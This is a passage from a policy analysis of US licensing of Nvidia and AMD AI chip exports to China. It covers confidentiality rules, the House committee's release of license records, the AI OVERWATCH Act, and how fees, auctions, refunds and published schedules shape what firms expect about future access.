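ECRA requires BIS to withhold license applications, its decisions on them and related information from the public unless the commerce secretary finds that release is in the national interest (50 U.S.C. § 4820(h)). The Freedom of Information Act can't override this. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's confidential business information without legal permission.

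There are sensible reasons for the secrecy. Competitors could learn from an application who a seller's customers are and what they plan to build. The file may also contain intelligence about the buyer, and applicants will be less frank if they expect publication. But secrecy also prevents companies from finding out whether BIS treated a rival better, and researchers from testing BIS decisions the way Fotak and colleagues tested tariff exemptions.

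Congress can see more license information than the public can. BIS must give license records to a committee with jurisdiction if its chair or senior minority member asks. The committee may publish confidential material only if the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. A 2025 law also requires BIS to report to Congress each year on applications to sell to companies on the Entity List or a list of military end users. The law doesn't use the Pentagon's list, which is the one that names Tencent and Alibaba.

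### The committee's release of license records

On November 19, 2026, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish the records of Nvidia's and AMD's license applications for China. The committee calls this the most detailed public disclosure in ECRA's history. The records listed quantities, large buyers and the firms that were to handle the chips, so outsiders could compare the approvals with the Pentagon's list for the first time.

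Nvidia responded that its limited H200 shipments "were legal and authorized by BIS", and AMD said it follows export law, according to Inquisitr. BIS pointed out that it tells Congress about denials as well as approvals. Congress couldn't judge how strict officials were from approvals alone. Representative Gregory Meeks said BIS appeared to have cleared the sales "with little scrutiny".

AMD's shares fell 7.7 percent that day and Nvidia's fell 3.3 percent, while the Nasdaq fell 2.2 percent. Investors may have reacted to the records or to the prospect of tighter rules. In either case, people who knew the figures earlier could have traded on them, which is an argument for publishing on a fixed schedule.

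Releases like this are a poor substitute for routine publication because they depend on a committee chair who wants one and a majority that agrees. A majority that supports the sales could leave embarrassing records unpublished, and one that opposes the sales could choose which records to release.

### Congressional review under the AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) would give Congress license records before BIS approves a sale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026. Its sponsors compare chips with weapons, and the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) notes that Congress has reviewed foreign arms sales since 1976.

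The most detailed account of the review is in a version that the committee's chairman offered in June, Mast's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). At least 30 days before approving a license for chips such as the H200, BIS would send two committees the application and the proposed license. The submission would have to include:

- the number and type of chips, the buyer and every license condition
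- a certification that the buyer does not and will not support China's military, intelligence or surveillance, with an explanation of how the conditions ensure this
- certifications that the sale won't reduce the supply of chips to Americans, the US lead in total computing power or national security
- the analysis behind each certification

Congress could block the sale by passing a joint resolution within the 30 days, or 60 days for submissions between July 10 and September 7. Otherwise the sale could go ahead without congressional approval. The resolution could name only the chips, the quantity and the buyer, so the rest of the file would stay confidential.

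The certification may matter more than the vote. BIS would have to certify that the government has no information that the buyer supports the Chinese military, which would be hard to do for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu or BYD while they are on the Pentagon's list. The June text would also cancel existing licenses and require BIS to refuse new ones until two weeks after the administration sends Congress a strategy for staying ahead in AI.

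Congress would rarely stop a sale by a direct vote. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) counts about 300 resolutions against arms sales since the 1970s, none of which stopped a sale, because the president can veto them. Congress has most of its influence earlier, when the State Department informally shows planned arms sales to senior committee members and generally waits if one of them objects. If chip licensing worked the same way, four people in Congress could each delay a sale in private. This would add a second check on BIS, but it would also give companies a reason to lobby those members for favors, as well as BIS.

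A few days before the committee vote on the bill, about a dozen conservative influencers posted very similar attacks on it within two days, and two of the posts contained the same typing error. Some of the accounts had ties to a public relations firm that had run undisclosed paid campaigns before. Nobody has identified who paid for the posts, if anyone did, and Nvidia, which opposed the bill, hasn't confirmed any connection.

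The bill isn't law yet. The Senate added a version to its annual defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). As of December 9, a version was in the House's final text of the defense bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days. The Business Times mentions the ban on Blackwell-class sales but not the 30-day review, so the review provision may have changed.

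### What the government could publish

| Method | Before the decision | Afterwards | Keep confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case review | Criteria for choosing buyers and quantities | Chips requested, approved and refused each quarter, time taken, number of objections from other departments; buyers' names after a delay | Contract prices, intelligence, reasons for refusing a named company |
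| Fixed fee | The rate, how officials value the chips, any exemptions | Money collected, chips covered, each exemption and its reason | Each buyer's price |
| Auction | Rules for bidders, license terms, reserve price, limits per buyer | Clearing price, winners, quantities, any later change to the terms | Losing bids, reasons for excluding a bidder |

Much of this has precedent. Britain publishes quarterly statistics on the export licenses it grants and refuses for military and dual-use goods, without naming the companies. The US government announces major arms sales with the country, the weapons, the quantity and an estimated value. The FCC usually requires anyone who lobbies its officials about a pending rule to file a public notice, generally within two business days. A similar rule at BIS would have put Nvidia's discussions of the H200 conditions on the public record. Discussions of a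 criminal investigation would need an exception, with a confidential log for the inspector general.

Publishing totals alone hides little when there are only two sellers. If BIS announced that it had approved 200,000 chips in a quarter, AMD could subtract its own approvals and learn Nvidia's number. BIS could protect sellers better by publishing the full list of buyers and quantities six months after each decision, when most of the orders would be settled and the information would be less useful to a rival.

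Refusals are more sensitive, because a company that learns exactly when BIS became suspicious of it may work out what American intelligence discovered. BIS could publish only the number of refusals, with broad reasons such as diversion risk or military ties, and let the inspector general check a random sample of the files. In an auction, publishing the losing bids would help researchers detect collusion, but it would also let a bidding ring check whether its members had kept their promises. BIS could give those bids to investigators immediately and publish them after several more sales.

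## What each method tells firms about future access

Nvidia books factory capacity months before it ships a chip, and a Chinese company that builds a data center around Nvidia's chips will probably want more of them in three years. Both therefore treat each licensing decision as evidence about later ones, and how much they can learn from it depends on the allocation method.

### Refusals, fees and prices

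Firms learn little from a refusal without reasons. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, officials refuse 24, of which 6 are dangerous. An outsider who hears of a refusal should raise their estimate of the chance that the company is dangerous from 10 percent to 25 percent. But the company already knows whether it works for the military, and the refusal doesn't help it decide whether to improve its safeguards, apply again next year or switch to Huawei.

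Approvals can show more, if firms can see them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the license records published by the House committee list 75,000 chips seven times. Three are Nvidia sales, to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The other four are AMD sales, to DiDi, Kuaishou and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. So Tencent got its 150,000 chips by combining 75,000 from each seller. The limit that officials discussed in March would have counted Nvidia and AMD chips together, but they apparently applied it per seller or per subsidiary instead. The difference matters to buyers because a limit per subsidiary would let them get more chips by creating another subsidiary.

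A fixed fee shows buyers the official price but not how scarce licenses are. At the $3,000 fee in the five-buyer example, D would get 71 percent of its request under a cap of 100,000 and 14 percent under a cap of 20,000. Without a cap, the number of licenses sold is good evidence of demand, but firms can use it only if officials publish it. Firms also learned from the American charges that the rate is negotiable, since the president settled for less than the opening demand both times.

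An auction produces a price that depends on demand, which is its main advantage here. But the price also depends on how much bidders trust the government to honor the license.

### A $7,000 license that might be cancelled

Suppose a license is worth $7,000 to a buyer, but the buyer sees a 30 percent chance that the government will cancel it before the chip ships. If the government keeps the money, the buyer will bid at most:

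- 70% × $7,000 = $4,900

If the government promises a refund when it cancels, the buyer pays only for licenses it can use, so it can bid the full $7,000. The government's average revenue is $4,900 with or without the refund, because it gives back $7,000 in 30 percent of cases. The refund moves the risk of cancellation from the buyer to the government.

An official who sees a price of $4,900 without refunds can't tell which of these situations produced it:

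| License value | Chance of cancellation | Bid without refund | Bid with refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,900 | 0 | $4,900 | $4,900 |
| $7,000 | 30% | $4,900 | $7,000 |
| $9,800 | 50% | $4,900 | $9,800 |

The first row is weak demand and the last is strong demand with a great deal of distrust. Officials could tell them apart by selling some licenses of each kind in the same auction. The chance of cancellation is then:

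- 1 − (price without refund ÷ price with refund) = 1 − ($4,900 ÷ $7,000) = 30%

This works only if bidders believe the refund promise, and they may doubt that a government that cancels licenses without warning would pay refunds. It also requires the seller to hold its chip price steady, as in the earlier auction examples.

A refund of the bid doesn't cover everything a buyer loses. If the buyer has already spent $2,000 per chip on a building it can't use for anything else, its highest refundable bid falls to about $6,140.

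The refundable price can also understate what the chips are worth, because the government is most likely to cancel licenses when the chips are most valuable. Suppose a license would be worth $12,000 in the situations where the government cancels, for example after a sudden advance in AI, and about $4,860 otherwise. The average is still $7,000, but even with a refund nobody would bid more than $4,860, because the buyer never gets to use the license when it is worth $12,000.

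Chinese buyers also face the risk that their own government will block the chips. If Beijing is equally likely to admit or block them, whatever Washington does, the bid without a refund falls to $2,450. If the United States refunds only its own cancellations, the bid is $3,500. The first bid is 70 percent of the second, which still implies a 30 percent chance of an American cancellation, so officials could measure distrust of Washington separately from the effect of Chinese import policy.

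### How Nvidia and AMD responded

When the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and materials it no longer expected to use. AMD took a charge of about $800 million for the MI308, its equivalent chip. Each charge was about a tenth of the company's revenue for the quarter. Both companies later recovered some of the loss. Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, and AMD reversed about $360 million of its charge at the end of 2025, after it could sell the chip in China again.

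A chip designed only for China is the riskiest kind to build ahead of a license, because few other customers want it. Suppose Nvidia could use the same factory capacity for a $30,000 chip with a guaranteed buyer. If there is a 30 percent chance that the China-only chip becomes unsellable, Nvidia must charge about $42,900 for it to expect the same revenue. The January 2026 rule reduces this risk because it covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States. If Nvidia can't sell an H200 to China, it can sell it to someone else, although the chip loses value every month.

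Nvidia is no longer counting on China. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there, about 2 percent of its $115.8 billion in revenue. Its commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion over the same quarter, so the company is investing heavily, but not because it expects H200 licenses. Its forecast of $130 billion for the following quarter includes no revenue from data center computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

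AsiaOne reported that interim chief executive Colette Kress didn't explain why shipments had stopped or say whether they would resume. Beijing's import limits, the November 2026 rule or the political pressure around Jensen Huang's resignation would each be enough to explain the halt. The board has created a committee to oversee export controls and trade risk, according to Technopolis News. Bloomberg quoted the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, telling investors that national security is "making major changes in our marketplace".

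Nvidia's forecast of zero revenue from licensed sales is only limited evidence that it expected few licenses. Investors punish companies that miss their forecasts, so companies leave out sales they can't control. But if Nvidia had expected a steady flow of licenses, it would presumably have included some of the revenue.

AMD has more to lose than Nvidia. Its data center revenue reached a record $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). The records show approvals for at least 300,000 AMD chips. At $20,000 each, which is a guess, they would bring in $6 billion, or about 70 percent of that quarter's data center revenue. Nvidia's 272,000 chips for the buyers named in the records would bring in about $8.2 billion at $30,000 each, less than 8 percent of its own quarterly data center revenue. Relative to its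 revenue, AMD would therefore gain more than Nvidia from a license it could rely on, and it would find it harder to walk away from an unreliable one.

Few of the approved chips have been delivered, so an investor who counted the approvals as future sales would have badly overestimated both companies' revenue from China.

### China's response to approved sales

Chinese officials began discouraging purchases soon after Washington allowed them. In the summer of 2025, they pressed companies to explain why they needed the H20 and questioned Nvidia about whether the chip had tracking and remote shutdown features, which Nvidia denied. That November, news outlets reported that China had ordered new data centers with state funding to use only Chinese chips.

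In 2026, Beijing moved from discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips to rationing them. By July, officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models, and total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Officials wanted companies to prefer Chinese chips for inference (running trained models), which gives Huawei and its domestic rivals customers while their chips are still too weak for much of the training.

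The policy doesn't seem to stem from weak demand among Chinese companies. By late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $920,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. A university bought two H200 cards that month for 437,350 yuan (about $67,000) each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). The high prices mostly reflect the shortage Beijing created, since hundreds of thousands of licensed chips were waiting across the border in Hong Kong. American officials could easily mistake these prices for the value of a US license.

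Chinese buyers have also turned to products that are less exposed to either government's licensing. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker than the H200 and comply with the export rules. At list price, the orders exceed $35 billion, nearly 15 times Nvidia's licensed H200-generation sales in its third quarter. These are orders rather than deliveries, and the buyers may have chosen the cards because they suit inference better. Still, a company that needs a dependable supply has good reason to accept a weaker chip that it can reorder.

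Beijing wanted its own chip industry before 2025 and would want one even if American licenses were completely reliable, though American unpredictability surely helped it make the case for domestic chips. Clearer US rules would probably change the plans of Nvidia and AMD, and to some extent those of Alibaba, more than Beijing's.

### What research shows about uncertainty

The best evidence that a threat alone can hold back trade comes from tariffs. In the 1990s, the United States charged China its ordinary low tariffs, but Congress could withdraw them every year. Withdrawing them would have raised the average tariff on Chinese goods from about 4 percent to about 31 percent. Congress never withdrew them, and the threat ended when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

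Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, compared products that had faced a large potential tariff increase with products that had faced a small one. Chinese exports grew faster in the first group, although the tariffs importers paid had barely changed. Handley and Limão estimate that removing the threat of higher tariffs explains more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005, and that it benefited American consumers as much as a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points would have.

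In the model, exporting requires an investment that a firm can't recover, such as adapting a product or finding distributors. A firm can gain by waiting to see whether the threat comes true, even if that is unlikely. A Chinese company makes this kind of investment when it writes its software for Nvidia's chips, as Nvidia did when it designed the H20.

The size of the effect may not carry over to chips. Handley and Limão studied thousands of exporters, many of them small, that could stay out of the American market until the risk passed. Chinese AI companies can't wait years for computing power, so they buy what they can now and look for a second supplier. Whether that hurts the United States depends on its goal. Uncertainty makes it harder to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, but it helps limit the number of chips in China, as a ban would to a greater degree. Huawei gets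 some of the benefit.

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani et al., 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to US export controls with similar companies that had no such customers. The affected suppliers' shares fell about 2.5 percent relative to what market movements would predict, an average loss of $857 million per supplier and $130 billion in total. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

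The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover, and the study found no sign that they replaced the lost business at home or in friendly countries. One explanation is that they expected the controls to spread. The controls applied to named buyers, so the figures don't show how suppliers would react to a cap or an auction. The figures do suggest that companies respond to the rules they expect as well as to the current ones.

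### Are security limits for sale?

Many objections to the 15 percent arrangement of August 2025 concerned the message it sent. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said it showed China and America's allies that American security principles are "negotiable for the right fee", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, expected other companies to seek similar deals, and industry lawyers wondered whether such a deal could cover buyers on the Entity List. Some BIS employees, including lawyers, learned of the arrangement from the news, which gave companies reason to think that meeting with the president mattered more than applying for a license.

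Elly Rostoum and Christopher Cytera took opposite views of the deal in comments from the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank. Rostoum argued that the deal's message to the Dutch government is "on your own". The Netherlands restricts what ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, can sell to China, partly at Washington's request. If Washington takes money for its own licenses, the Dutch may ask why ASML should give up sales. Cytera thought China would develop the chips anyway, so American taxpayers might as well collect something in the meantime.

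Rostoum's argument is plausible, but much of it applies to free licenses too. ASML loses Chinese sales for the sake of a joint policy whether or not Nvidia pays for its exemption. The payment mainly makes the American motive harder to identify. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* finds it unclear whether the policy is meant to win trade concessions, raise revenue or keep China behind.

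Defenders of auctions can reply that a fixed cap, sold openly, is a firmer commitment than a limit officials negotiate with each company. Companies might get more chips by offering more money in a negotiation, and they certainly can by paying more in fees if there is no cap. In an auction of 100,000 licenses, buyers get 100,000 chips in total whether they bid $7,000 or $17,000 per license.

The government could still raise the cap next year to earn more. How tempting that is depends on the method. In the five-buyer example, with honest bids and a steady chip price:

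| Cap | Auction price | Auction revenue | Revenue from a $5,000 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $10,000 | $500 million | $250 million |
| 100,000 | $7,000 | $700 million | $500 million |
| 120,000 | $4,000 | $480 million | $550 million |
| 140,000 | $2,000 | $280 million | $550 million |

The Treasury never loses money by loosening the cap under a fee, but under an auction it would lose a lot by raising the cap well past 100,000, because extra licenses lower the price of all of them. If the safe number were 50,000, though, an auction would also tempt officials to exceed it.

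An auction separates the money from the quantity better than a deal does, at least within a single sale. It does much less to show whether the cap will last, which is what China and the allies care about most. BIS can change its rules with almost no warning. It filed the November 2026 rule for public inspection on a Monday and put it into effect that Thursday, and Morrison Foerster notes that the rule contained major changes companies hadn't expected. Beijing would have little reason to treat a cap in such a rule as permanent, however openly BIS sold the licenses. A cap in a statute would be more believable, because the president couldn't raise it alone.

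A believable cap also has a drawback. If Beijing knows that 100,000 American chips will arrive each year, it can plan Huawei's production around them.

### Longer licenses, published schedules and compensation

**Multi-year licenses.** A longer license gives firms little assurance if BIS can revoke it at any time. Suppose a license allows one chip a year for four years, each worth $7,000 to the buyer, and the buyer expects a 10 percent chance of cancellation each year, starting before the first chip. The license is worth about $21,700, compared with $28,000 if there were no risk of cancellation.

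Selling licenses for future years would also reveal what bidders expect. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with sulfur dioxide allowances, auctioning some that power plants couldn't use for seven years. If licenses for 2027 sold for $7,000 and licenses for 2030 for $1,000, with refunds on both, buyers would probably be expecting Chinese chips to catch up by 2030. They might also expect the H200 to be obsolete by then, so the license should cover a level of performance that rises over time. The government could commit to the number of licenses for each year and still review buyers annually, so that it could drop a bad one.

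ITIF proposes a published schedule under which American chipmakers would wait a fixed time, such as 6 or 12 months, before accepting Chinese orders for a new chip, with sales to companies on security lists banned. Chipmakers and Chinese buyers could then plan ahead, and Nvidia would have no reason to design special chips for China. But a predictable rule can still be loose: Nvidia began shipping Blackwell chips around the end of 2024, so a 12-month wait would already have allowed sales to China that Congress is now trying to prevent. A schedule could also lead buyers to postpone orders when a better chip is a few months away. A stricter schedule, such as one that allows only chips two generations old, would be just as easy to plan for.

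Refunding buyers for cancelled licenses gives the government a reason not to cancel lightly, since cancelling 100,000 licenses sold at $7,000 each would cost it $700 million. Firms can therefore rely on the licenses more, but officials might hesitate to cancel even when they have a good security reason. The government could limit this problem by refunding only the purchase price, not the buyer's other losses, and by paying nothing when a buyer has broken its license conditions.

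A promise to refund a firm that loses its license has to be in a contract or a statute. In Mitchell Arms v. United States (1993), the government had revoked a company's permits to import rifles. A federal appeals court refused compensation because the permits gave the company no property right that the government had to pay for. In Mobil Oil v. United States (2000), two oil companies had paid $156 million for leases off North Carolina before Congress passed a law that delayed their drilling plans. The Supreme Court ordered the government to return the money because it had broken a contract. An ordinary BIS license is closer to the rifle permit, so a bidder should treat its payment as nonrefundable unless the terms of sale clearly promise a refund.
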